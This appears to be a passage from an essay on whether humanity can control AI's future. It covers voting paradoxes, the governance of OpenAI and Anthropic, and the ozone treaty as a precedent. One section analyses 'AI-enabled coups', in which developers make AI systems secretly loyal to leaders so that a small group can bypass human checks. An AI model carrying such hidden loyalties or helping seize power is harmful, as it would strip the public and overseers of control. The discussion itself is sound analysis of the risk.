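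The agents in the budget experiment also had unequal influence. In 5,947 simulated discussions, the final budget was closer to someone's wishes if they told their agent to write longer messages, cooperate less or ask for specific numbers. Speaking later also helped, and the underlying model mattered too. Anthis and colleagues then tried the process with 746 people. Their average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 when they joined the discussion themselves, 6.9 when an agent spoke for them, and 6.1 when a single AI interviewed them and wrote the policy alone. All the other members of each discussion were AI personas, so these ratings measure how the process feels and are little evidence of how a real public would resolve its disagreements.

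### A majority cycle

Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, want a citizens' assembly, independent of labs and governments, to help set the speed of AI development. There is some public support for slowing down. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reports a poll in which half of the voters said AI was moving too fast. But "too fast" doesn't specify what an assembly should do instead. Suppose the assembly has three options (pause, regulate or race) and its members form three blocs of equal size.

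| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Pause | Regulate | Race |
| Moderate | Regulate | Race | Pause |
| All-or-nothing | Race | Pause | Regulate |

The last bloc thinks regulation would give up the country's lead without making anyone safer, so if it can't race, it would rather stop than regulate.

Each bloc ranks the options sensibly, but majority votes don't give the assembly a consistent ranking. The cautious and all-or-nothing blocs prefer pausing to regulating, so pausing wins that vote by two to one. The cautious and moderate blocs prefer regulating to racing, and the moderate and all-or-nothing blocs prefer racing to pausing, so those votes pass by the same margin. Whatever the assembly chooses, two-thirds of its members prefer one particular alternative. This is a majority cycle, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth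 century.

The chair of the assembly can now get any result she likes, because the option she holds back for the second vote always wins. If the first vote is between pausing and regulating, pausing wins and then loses to racing. If it is between regulating and racing, regulating wins and then loses to pausing. If it is between racing and pausing, racing wins and then loses to regulating.

### The discursive dilemma

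A group that votes on separate statements, as the participants did in 2023, can also contradict itself. Suppose everyone agrees to deploy an AI system if and only if it is both safe and needed.

| Bloc | Is it safe? | Is it needed? | Deploy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Suppose two-thirds of voters think an AI system is safe, two-thirds think it is needed, and two-thirds reject deploying it, even though deployment follows from those two beliefs. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Each voter is consistent, because only the third who hold both beliefs support deployment. The chair can't have caused the result by choosing the order of the votes, because all three could take place at once.

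A high enough threshold prevents this contradiction. If more than two-thirds of a group accept each of three statements, fewer than a third reject each one, so at least one person must accept all three. If that person is consistent, the statements can't contradict each other. The 2023 cut-off was just above two-thirds, so three linked statements that contradict each other couldn't all have passed if everybody had voted consistently on all of them. But such a threshold leaves some questions unanswered. In the example above, the group would conclude nothing about safety, need or deployment, and somebody else would have to decide whether to switch the system on.

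### Arrow's theorem and Riker's conclusion

One might hope that some cleverer rule than majority voting would avoid cycles. In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this hope is vain if we also want the rule to meet some modest conditions. He considered rules that turn the rankings of two or more people over at least three options into one ranking for the group, and asked for the following:

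- The rule works for any rankings people might have, and always produces a ranking without cycles.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too.
- How the group ranks two options depends only on how people rank those two, and not on their opinion of a third.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences always become the group's whatever the others want.

No rule satisfies all of them. Majority voting violates the first condition, as happened in the assembly. A points system avoids cycles but violates the third. If each bloc's first choice gets 2 points and its second gets 1, all three options in the assembly get 3 points. If the cautious bloc then comes to prefer regulation to a pause, pausing drops to 2 points and falls behind racing, although nobody has changed their mind about which of those two is better.

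Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only rankings, so it doesn't cover coherent extrapolated volition, which also depends on how strongly people want things.

William Riker, the political scientist who compared "the will of the majority" to a two-sided triangle, drew the most pessimistic conclusion. He argued in *Liberalism against Populism* (1982) that it is meaningless to treat the outcome of a vote as the will of the people. His first reason was that different reasonable voting rules can pick different winners from the same opinions, and there is no neutral ground for preferring one rule. His second was that a result may come from strategic voting or from a skilful chair exploiting a cycle, and we can't tell whether it did because we never see what voters really think. He still thought that letting voters throw out officials they dislike was reason enough to have democracy.

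If Riker is right, humanity has no collective will, so it could not steer the future even in principle. At most, it could have some power to make corrections.

### Replies to Riker

Gerry Mackie's *Democracy Defended* (2003) disputes the factual evidence for this argument. Riker had reported cycles behind several major events, including American disputes over slavery before the Civil War. Mackie argued that nearly all of these cases depend on mistaken guesses about what the politicians wanted.

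Cycles are not very common in theory either. If every voter in a large electorate picks one of the six possible rankings of three options at random, the chance of a cycle is about 8.8%, and real opinions usually have more structure than that. In 2014 Adrian Van Deemen reviewed studies of 265 elections and found cycles in 25 of them, or 9.4%. That share may be too high because researchers have more reason to publish when they find a cycle.

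I expect Mackie's reply to work less well for votes on how to divide something. If three equal blocs vote on how to share the wealth that AI produces, and each wants as much as possible, then for any split, two of the blocs can vote for another that gives them both more. For example, a split of 50, 50 and 0 loses to 60, 0 and 40, which loses to 0, 50 and 50.

Discussion may help with a cycle like the assembly's, which arises only because the all-or-nothing bloc ranks the middle option last. If that bloc came to prefer regulating to pausing, regulating would beat each of the other options by two to one. In 1948 Duncan Black showed that majority cycles can't occur among an odd number of voters if everyone sees the options as lying on a single line and prefers those closer to their favourite. Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean (2013) compared people's rankings before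 and after deliberative polls, the method Stanford used for its forum on AI agents. After discussion, more of the rankings fitted a single line, especially on issues that had received little public attention.

This is good evidence against Riker, since people don't have to agree on what is best, only on what they are disagreeing about. However, the briefings and moderators may help decide what the disagreement is about, in which case a collective will that exists only after a well-run discussion is partly the work of whoever ran it.

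In 2002 List and Pettit proved a counterpart of Arrow's theorem for judgements: no rule that treats all people alike and all propositions alike can always turn consistent individual opinions into complete and consistent group ones. Their *Group Agency* (2011) responds to the discursive dilemma by explaining how a group can still be a coherent agent. The group can vote on the premises and accept whatever follows, which in the example above means deploying the system. It can then give reasons for its decisions and stick to those reasons over time.

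I find this procedure less attractive when the decision is dangerous, because the system runs even though two-thirds of the group think it shouldn't. The second bloc can prevent this by pretending to think the system is unsafe, so people can gain by lying about their reasons. Someone also has to choose the premises.

Ingham gives the most radical reply in *Rule by Multiple Majorities* (2019). He accepts that there may be no popular will, but denies that popular control requires one. Roughly, a group has control if the decision would go its way whenever its members agreed and cared enough. In the assembly, any two blocs form a majority, so they could get any option they both put first. All three pairs have this power at the same time, even though the cycle means that the blocs don't currently agree.

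This seems to me the best answer. It also shows what was missing in 2023, when nothing would have obliged Anthropic to use a rule it disliked, even if most of the participants had united behind it. But on Ingham's account, many overlapping majorities are in control, and none of them is humanity as a whole.

### One vote in eight billion

Suppose everyone alive could vote on the future of AI. How much control would one person have?

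A vote changes the result only if all the others split exactly evenly. If N other people vote independently, each equally likely to choose either side, the chance of an even split is about √(2/(πN)). For N = 8 billion, that is about 0.0000089, so a person would decide the result about once in every 112,000 such votes.

Even this is far too optimistic, because it assumes that each voter is exactly as likely to vote yes as no. If each has a 50.1% chance of voting yes, the expected majority is 16 million, and the chance of a tie is a decimal point followed by almost 7,000 zeros. More realistically, we don't know in advance how the public leans. If the probability of a yes vote is equally likely to be anything from 40% to 60%, the chance that a single vote is decisive is about 1 in 1.6 billion.

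A single vote doesn't give a person control by Chin and colleagues' definition, because nobody can reliably achieve a goal with it. In the evenly split case, a voter gets the result she wants about 50.0004% of the time, compared with 50% for someone who stays at home. Weighting votes by country would raise some people's chances and lower others', but it wouldn't give any ordinary person control.

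Equal votes don't guarantee equal control if some people can coordinate and others can't. In the same evenly split electorate, the two sides typically differ by around 90,000 votes. About 180,000 people who always vote together would decide the result 95% of the time, although they are only 0.002% of humanity. Real electorates are less evenly split, so in practice the group would have to be much larger.

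On Pettit's account, individual control means having an equal share in what the group controls. This explains why it would be wrong to take away someone's vote even though that vote will never decide an outcome. But as Estlund said of Pettit's theory, a group can be in control without any particular member being in control. On Ingham's account, a person belongs to a great many possible majorities, each of which could get its way, and plays as large a part in each as any other member. That is worth something to people who can find allies, but not much to a permanent minority. Individuals can have control in the ordinary sense only over things that we don't decide by a vote of eight billion people.

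### Sen's liberal paradox

Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that private choices can conflict with even the mildest form of collective choice. In his example, a prude and his lewd neighbour might each read the only copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel notorious for its sex scenes. The prude would prefer that nobody read it, but would rather read it himself than expose his neighbour to it. The neighbour would most like the prude to read it, would next prefer to read it himself, and would least like it to go unread.

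Most liberals would let the prude and his neighbour each decide about his own reading. The prude would rather nobody read the book than read it himself, while the neighbour would rather read it than have nobody read it. But both men would rather the prude read it than the neighbour. If we respect all these preferences, the prude reading it is better than the neighbour reading it, which is better than nobody reading it, which is better than the prude reading it. Sen proved that if people may have any preferences, no rule can always respect both unanimous preferences and the right of at least two people to each decide one private matter.

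If a prude and his neighbour each decide privately whether to read a book, the neighbour reads it and the prude doesn't, even though both would have preferred that only the prude read it. Similarly, some people object so strongly to others' use of AI companions, chatbots that act as friends or lovers, that they would accept restrictions on themselves to stop it. A better way of counting votes won't help, because the problem comes from unanimous preferences, which almost every voting rule respects. We have to decide what the vote is about before we decide how to count it.

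The prude might agree to read the book if his neighbour leaves it alone. Whether to allow this deal depends on whether people may trade away their private rights, which is again a question about the domain.

OpenAI's promise of both individual freedom and collective control is therefore incomplete until OpenAI says where one stops and the other begins. A vote alone can't settle that, because people would first have to agree to put the boundary to a vote, much as they have to agree on who votes. The two contradictory statements that failed in 2023, about the common good and individual liberty, were attempts to answer this question.

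### A deployed AI as a social choice function

Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, apply social choice theory to AI systems themselves. A social choice function takes people's preferences over some options and selects one. They describe a deployed AI in the same way:

f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = Y

Here X is the input (such as a user's question), P₁ to Pₙ are the stated preferences of n stakeholders, and Y is the output. The stakeholders are everyone the system affects, which can include the general public. In the paper's example, a chatbot helps school pupils choose a degree. The education authorities want it to cover public and private institutions, parents want information about scholarships, and eight institutions each want to feature prominently. A pupil asks what to study if she likes video games. Each possible answer is like a candidate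 in an election, and the ten stakeholders are the voters.

We can then test the AI as we would test a voting rule. Participation requires that stating your preferences never gets you a worse outcome than keeping quiet. An AI could fail this test if it used what people told it for its own purposes. Pareto efficiency rules out an answer if another available answer is at least as good for everybody and better for somebody. Anonymity requires the AI to treat all stakeholders alike, but Bachmann and colleagues point out that a system can do this by ignoring them all equally, as many current systems do.

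AI systems are too complex and unpredictable for anyone to prove that they always meet such conditions, so Bachmann and colleagues suggest counting how often they fail. A tester could run the system once with the stakeholders' preferences and once without them. If the stakeholders prefer the second answer, consulting them has made the answer worse.

One of their tests, a version of the majority criterion, forbids an answer whenever most stakeholders prefer another available one. If the stakeholders are the three blocs of the assembly and an AI is asked whether to pause, regulate or race, every answer breaks the rule because the blocs' preferences form a cycle. A low score might therefore mean either that the AI ignores people's preferences or that those preferences are cyclic, and a tester would have to check the preferences to tell which.

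Bachmann and colleagues also want systems to be fair over time, so that a group that makes up a given percentage of stakeholders can influence at least that percentage of the decisions. This would be a sensible solution for a chatbot that answers millions of questions, because the three blocs could take turns, but it wouldn't help with a single irreversible decision, such as whether to release a system that nobody can recall.

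Bachmann and colleagues would also seek collective input on some of the most important decisions made before there is a system to test, starting with whether to build it. Stakeholders could set conditions for its release, such as a maximum error rate, by taking the median of their answers. If three equal blocs want 1%, 2% and 10%, the limit is 2%, and the bloc that wants 10% gains nothing by asking for 50%. Majority preferences can't cycle either, because the limits lie on a line, as long as each bloc prefers limits closer to its own.

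Bachmann and colleagues deliberately exclude the company that makes the AI from the n stakeholders, because the company chooses f. A system could therefore pass all their tests, and the company could replace it the next day with one that ignores everyone.

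## AI companies that claim to act for humanity

When OpenAI and Anthropic consulted the public, a few people inside each company decided what to do with the answers. Both companies claim to act on humanity's behalf. If they do, humanity did not necessarily lose control, because a decision by a dozen directors might count as its own, much as a guardian's signature counts as a child's.

OpenAI's 2018 charter makes the claim most directly. It promises that artificial general intelligence, defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, will benefit all of humanity. It also says that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary must put another person's interests before his own. The charter also commits OpenAI to avoiding uses of AI that unduly concentrate power.

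### Who could overrule whom at OpenAI

In 2023 OpenAI was a charity that controlled a commercial subsidiary. The charity's six-member board could dismiss the chief executive, and nobody had formal authority to overrule it. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the subsidiary but had no seat on the board.

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned after four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* The directors had formal but not effective control over who ran OpenAI, because little of the company would have remained without its staff.

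The board won some concessions. One of the four, Adam D'Angelo, kept his seat, and Altman stayed off the board until the following March and accepted an outside investigation. The investigation found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concerns about safety, had led to his dismissal. The episode is therefore weak evidence of what employees would do if a board stopped a product because it was dangerous. It is better evidence of who could overrule whom, since the employees and Microsoft reversed a decision by the only people with a formal duty to humanity. Many employees had a financial reason to want Altman back, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion.

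In October 2025, OpenAI's commercial arm became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance investors' returns against a stated public purpose. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the shares and kept the power to appoint and remove every director of the company. Microsoft received about 27% without that power. The Foundation can therefore overrule the company's board by replacing it, and the board can overrule Altman.

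Under a memorandum with California's attorney general, the Foundation's safety committee can also halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. This power is probably easier to use than the power to dismiss Altman, since employees are less likely to resign over a delayed product. But unless the committee steps in, Stokel-Walker explains, the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough.

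Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would largely be overruling themselves. The exceptions include Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee and sits only on the Foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings without a vote. Ellen Aprill, a charity law specialist whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the charity mainly handing out grants. She still worries about directors who sit on both boards, because "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

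### Anthropic's trust and its flotation

Anthropic gave the job of protecting its mission to a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, and they elect four of the company's seven directors.

The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, describes how the board worked in early October 2026. Ordinary shareholders elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president. Investors with preferred shares elected one director, and the trust could fill the other four seats, one of which was empty. The chief executive broke ties, so if the trust's three directors had opposed the other three, Dario Amodei would have decided the vote, even though the trust had the right to fill a majority of the seats.

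Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American law requires before a public offering, describes a new Class F share held by a company that the seven founders own. That single share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of every director whom the trust doesn't choose. According to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, Anthropic's leaders had never had extra voting power before.

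The founders own only about 10% of Anthropic, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Each has one vote on how to use the special share, so any four can direct it. The trust kept its four board seats, but the other three now depend on the founders. The flotation made a great many people part-owners of Anthropic but gave them no control over it, because they can be outvoted however many shares they hold.

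Humanity may lose nothing if the founders keep the votes, since shareholders aren't humanity either and could press the company to release a profitable model that it ought to hold back. The founders' case is that they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to a draft quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*.

It is less clear whether the founders can overrule the trust. According to loops, the company's certificate of incorporation gave other shareholders no way to do so in October, so any such power had to come from the trust's own agreement, which wasn't public then. Anthropic said in 2023 that sufficiently large majorities of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule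 the trust. If so, the trust controls the board only as long as the people it oversees allow it to.

The two companies now divide the main powers as follows.

| Decision | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing most of the directors | Foundation | Trust |
| Choosing the other directors | Foundation | Founders |
| Dismissing the chief executive | Company's board | Company's board |
| Stopping a release | Chief executive or the Foundation's safety committee | Unclear from the filing |
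| Choosing the overseers' successors | Foundation's directors | Trustees |

Anthropic's trustees could replace directors who approved a dangerous release, but they couldn't stop the release themselves. The newsletter Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the IPO filing expressly denies them authority over strategy and daily management.

### The conditions for acting as a trustee

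Suppose an uncle manages money that his niece inherited. He acts for her, rather than just in a way that suits her, if he meets three conditions. He has a mandate from the will, he has a duty that she can enforce by suing him if he spends the money on himself, and she can remove him once she is an adult. English courts have held since 1841 that adult beneficiaries who are together entitled to everything in a trust can end it and take the property. John Locke applied the same idea to government in 1689. He argued that a legislature holds its power in trust and that the people may remove it if it betrays them.

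Removal matters here because a guardian may serve a young child very well, but that doesn't put her in control.

Neither company has a mandate from humanity. Each wrote its own purpose, which in Anthropic's case is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust's mandate normally comes from whoever provides the property, so a defender could reply that the niece didn't appoint her uncle either. But people can only put into trust what belongs to them, so Anthropic's founders can ask trustees to use a share in their company for everyone's good but can't authorise anybody to decide the future of eight billion other people.

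OpenAI's duty is more enforceable because the attorneys general of California and Delaware can take a charity to court for neglecting its purpose. In 2025, they also made their consent to OpenAI's new structure conditional on the Foundation having certain powers. Both officials answer to voters, but only in their own states, which together have about half a percent of the world's population.

The duties of the companies' own directors are weaker. Under Delaware law, a public benefit corporation's stated benefit does not give its directors a duty to members of the public. Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance their aims, and they normally need 2% of the shares. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts the flotation price at $83 a share, or about $1.1 trillion for the whole company, so 2% would be worth $22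 billion. Once a company is listed, $2 million worth is enough, or about 24,000 shares at that price. The flotation took away investors' influence over the board, but it also made the stake they need to sue about ten thousand times smaller. A suit would still be hard to win, because the law gives directors wide discretion over the balance.

Both companies fail the removal criterion because the public cannot dismiss the Foundation's directors or Anthropic's trustees, who choose their own successors. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that choosing five people for such decisions is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

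Elected officials have power over central bankers even though voters can't dismiss them, so central banks don't show that this standard is too strict. When Ben Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, the president had nominated him, the Senate had confirmed him, and Congress could have rewritten the bank's mandate at any time. No elected body has comparable powers over the Anthropic trust he joined in June 2026. Humanity as a whole has no body that could remove a trustee, so no company could fully meet the standard today. But a company could give that power to someone who answers to a wide public, and neither company has done so.

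### How AI labour could free a small group from everyone else

OpenAI's employees could reverse the board's 2023 decision to fire Sam Altman because the company needed them. Rulers have long depended on their subordinates in the same way. David Hume observed in 1741 that a Roman emperor might drive his subjects like animals, but had to win over the guards who enforced his rule.

To seize or keep power, a small group has so far needed soldiers, officials and skilled workers to cooperate. If enough of them refuse, the group fails. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in "AI-Enabled Coups" (2025) that advanced AI could remove this check, because the group could replace whoever refused with AI systems that do the same work. They say the danger is greater if developers make AI systems loyal to particular leaders, if developers hide such loyalties from everyone else, or if a few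 people have exclusive access to the most capable systems. The heads of AI companies and of governments would be best placed to take advantage.

If AI had been able to do the work of OpenAI's staff in 2023, their threat to resign would have carried little weight, and the board could have kept Altman out. Someone who trusted the charter might welcome that. But if Altman had kept control of the AI systems, he could have ignored the board, the staff and the charter. Automation would have helped whoever controlled the systems, whether or not that person cared about humanity's interests. These companies are also trying to automate their staff's work. thezvi takes Anthropic's core business plan to be AI that improves AI, which would leave the company less dependent on its researchers.

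There are good reasons to doubt that a group could get this far. It would have to replace almost everyone whose cooperation it needs, including people who do physical work, and those it couldn't replace might gain bargaining power. Rival companies and states would have AI too. Developers could also build systems that refuse to help anyone seize power. Davidson and colleagues recommend this, as well as audits for hidden loyalties. These obstacles make success less likely, but most of them depend on other people acting while the group still needs them. For instance, a rule that AI must refuse to help anyone seize power is only as secure as the arrangements that stop the company from changing it.

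### Concentrated control as a stage

A defender of the companies could accept all this and say that a few careful people should hold power only until humanity is able to share it. The Arbital entry similarly advises leaving extrapolation to a second AI. There are also encouraging historical cases, such as British elites giving more men the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884.

The elites' reasons for extending the vote matter, but scholars disagree about what they were. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue in "Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?" (2000) that elites feared revolution. In their account, a promise to help the poor later wouldn't have calmed anyone, because the elite could break it once the danger had passed, whereas the vote was hard to take back. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico dispute this in "Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?" (2004), arguing that much of the British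 elite gained from reform because a larger electorate pushed politicians to spend money on services such as clean water and sewers instead of on favours.

AI labour could weaken both motives. A group that doesn't need workers has less to fear from a strike and less to gain from keeping them healthy. It might share power anyway, as George Washington did when he gave up command of his army in 1783, but humanity would then be relying on the group's character.

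Anthropic's filing contains one compulsory transfer of votes. The founders' special share lapses once fewer than three of the seven have remained in their joint company for 90 days, but its votes then go to the other shareholders, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board would also split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, a device that companies once used to fend off takeovers. The trust's share never expires. thezvi expects the founders' share to outlast the date by which Anthropic anticipates the singularity, the point at which AI progress outpaces human understanding.

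Neither company has set a date or a condition for handing control to a wider public. Even if one did, someone would need the power to enforce the promise when it fell due, and by then the company might not need anyone else's cooperation. A promise to share power is therefore most credible if the transfer happens while the company still depends on its employees, its suppliers and the courts.

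## The ozone treaty and the attempts at a counterpart for AI

Governments have a better claim than AI companies to act for humanity, because together they represent almost everyone, at least nominally. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they agreed to limit the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. The layer is now recovering. Chin and colleagues give this as their example of a control loop that worked at the scale of humanity. It is probably the best evidence that humanity can set a goal and achieve it.

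### Detecting the damage and deciding to act

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. CFCs are so stable that almost nothing near the ground breaks them down. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out where they end up. They drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms, and each of these destroys ozone in two steps:

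Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out unchanged and can start again, so a single atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules.

The measurements came a decade later, in 1985, when Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third since the 1960s. An American satellite had recorded similar losses, but the software that processed its data had flagged the lowest values as suspect, so it was lucky that the British team was also measuring from the ground.

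Two months before that report, governments had signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to research and cooperation but set no limits. They agreed on limits in Montreal in September 1987, before scientists had confirmed that CFCs were causing the Antarctic losses. The first limits were modest. Under the terms in *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2018), each industrialised country had to halve its consumption of the main CFCs from its 1986 level. Its production could exceed that limit by up to 15% of the 1986 level, partly to supply developing countries.

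Later decisions went much further, and the parties have now phased out about 99% of the chemicals the treaty controls. A 2022 assessment for the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The Antarctic date is 92 years after Molina and Rowland's paper, because CFCs stay in the air for decades after production stops.

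This recovery depended on regulating CFCs. Paul Newman and colleagues (2009) simulated a world without that regulation, in which about two-thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065.

### How the parties tighten their own limits

The limits that the ozone treaty set in 1987 would have failed, because halving emissions of a chemical that lasts for up to a century only slows its buildup. The treaty succeeded because the parties could change those limits.

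Expert panels assess the evidence at least every four years. The other parties must receive a party's proposal for a tighter limit at least six months before they meet. The parties must first try to reach a consensus. If they can't, two-thirds of those present and voting can adopt the change, which the treaty calls an adjustment. It then binds every party, including those that voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it. *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol* quotes the rule that an adjustment normally comes into force six months after the official notice goes out.

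The limit on the main CFCs in industrialised countries changed as follows.

| Meeting | Limit |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Half the 1986 level from mid-1998 |
| London, 1990 | Zero from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Zero from 1996, with small exemptions |

*Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) dates the London decision to 29 June 1990 and its entry into force to 7 March 1991, just over eight months later. The Copenhagen changes, which the *Montreal Protocol Handbook* describes as binding on all parties, took effect the September after they were adopted.

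Some adjustments are tiny. *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* records that in 1995 the parties lowered the percentage used to set the cap on HCFCs, a less harmful substitute for CFCs, from 3.1 to 2.8. The cap is a country's HCFC consumption in 1989 plus that percentage of its CFC consumption in the same year, with each chemical weighted by the damage it does. The allowance of a country that had used 100,000 weighted tonnes of CFCs therefore fell by 300 tonnes.

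A state that joins the Montreal Protocol accepts the limits already in it and agrees in advance to later ones that it can't block alone. The parties can therefore correct their goal when they learn that it was too weak. In practice they have made their adjustments by consensus, but a government has less reason to hold out when it knows it could lose a vote.

This power has limits. The parties can adjust the figures only for chemicals already on the list. To add a new one they need an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. They needed one in 2016 to restrict HFCs, substitutes that spare the ozone layer but strongly heat the climate. A state can also leave the treaty by giving a year's notice once its first limits have bound it for four years.

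Leaving the ozone treaty is unattractive because the parties restrict trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside it. They also pay into a fund that helps developing countries comply. Atmospheric monitoring makes cheating hard. Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in 2018 that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers traced much of the rise to eastern China, the Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell.

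### States as humanity

If "humanity" controlled the ozone layer, it did so through states with one vote each. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same vote as India, with about 1.46 billion, so each citizen of Tuvalu has about 146,000 times as much weight as a citizen of India. If all 197 states that are party to the treaty voted, the 132 least populous would cast two-thirds of the votes, although less than a tenth of the world's people live in them.

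The original rule gave more weight to states that consumed more of the controlled chemicals, regardless of their population. An adjustment needed the support of states that together accounted for at least half of all consumption, so the industrialised countries, which consumed most of the CFCs, could block any change they disliked. An amendment published by UNEP, the UN Environment Programme, replaced the consumption requirement with a majority among developing countries and a separate majority among the rest. The 132 smallest states could also meet that requirement.

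Neither rule comes close to giving each person an equal share of control, as Philip Pettit requires. This mattered less because hardly anybody wants more ultraviolet light, and when people agree on a goal, almost any aggregation rule will select it. Countries did disagree about who should pay, and India's single vote was a poor measure of its influence on that question. India and China stayed out of the treaty until the parties agreed in 1990 to set up the fund. They could hold out because hundreds of millions of new refrigerators full of CFCs would have undone everyone else's cuts.

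### The objection that humanity was never in control

Several writers deny that humanity has any control to lose. In *Are We Losing Control?*, the engineer Edward A. Lee finds it absurd that 7.8 billion people could collectively control anything and concludes, "We never had control, and we can't lose what we don't have." He thinks technology evolves much as species do, with engineers supplying the mutations and users and markets determining which ones spread. In his view, society can nudge this process but can't direct it.

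Ben Garfinkel notes in *A thought on how we describe existential risks from misaligned AI* that nobody decided ten thousand years ago that farming should replace hunting and gathering, or that large states, widespread slavery and more disease should follow. Assadi explains in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* how this could happen without anyone wanting it. Farmland feeds more people than the same area of hunting ground, so farming societies had larger populations and tended to win fights over land. Their neighbours could move away, die or take up farming themselves, even though early farmers were hungrier and sicker than foragers.

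Assadi thinks competition will keep determining the future in this way unless a world government stops it, states coordinate very closely, or defence becomes so much easier than attack that communities can ignore their rivals. On this view, the chance that humanity fails to choose its future is at least the chance that none of these happens. Suppose each has a 60% chance of happening if the ones before it have not. The chance that none happens is then 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4%, so even someone this optimistic should put the risk at 6.4% or more.

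The economist Robin Hanson makes a more moderate claim in *Humanity Can't Steer Its Future Much* (2014). He compares humanity to a person clinging to a log in a fast river at night. The person can't choose the river and can reach only a few of the places ahead, but might avoid a rock if he sees it early enough.

The ozone treaty is a counterexample to Lee's claim. Governments identified an outcome they wanted, changed what factories all over the world produced, and measured the result. Ending nearly all production of a profitable group of chemicals is more than a nudge. The treaty doesn't refute Hanson, though, because governments dealt with one hazard of industrialisation, and nobody has ever voted on whether the world should industrialise.

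Even so, this is enough to answer the objection, because control is relative to a goal. Humanity can control the ozone layer without controlling the course of history, and it can lose the control it has. If AI made governments unable to agree on a limit, detect violations or change what companies do, humanity would lose an ability it demonstrably had in 1987.

One reply to Garfinkel suggests that AI threatens humanity's potential to control its future, which humanity could lose without ever having used it. Another adds that AI may settle whether humanity gains that control, making this both the first and the last chance to take it. Garfinkel would rather state the worry more exactly. In the film *The Matrix*, people kept in a simulation by machines may have no less influence over the distant future than hunter-gatherers did, but they have much less control over their own lives.

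The argument from potential again depends on who the holder is. Assadi would say that humanity had chosen its future if some group of humans, possibly a single company, once decided which goals to give to AI systems that then ran society. The ozone treaty meets a more demanding standard, because nearly every government joined it.

### Why the success may not carry over to AI

Governments have had far less success controlling greenhouse gases than CFCs, partly because few companies made CFCs. DuPont alone produced about a quarter of the world's supply. AI is also concentrated in a few companies, at least for now. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that three companies supplied 88% of the market for business access to language models through programming interfaces in late 2025.

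A bigger difference is the availability of substitutes. People who bought refrigerators wanted cold food and didn't care which gas produced it, so DuPont could stop making CFCs and sell HFCs instead. With advanced AI, customers are often paying for the same property that worries people. The ability to carry out long projects without supervision, for example, makes a system both valuable and dangerous. A safer product that did less wouldn't be a substitute in the way that HFCs were.

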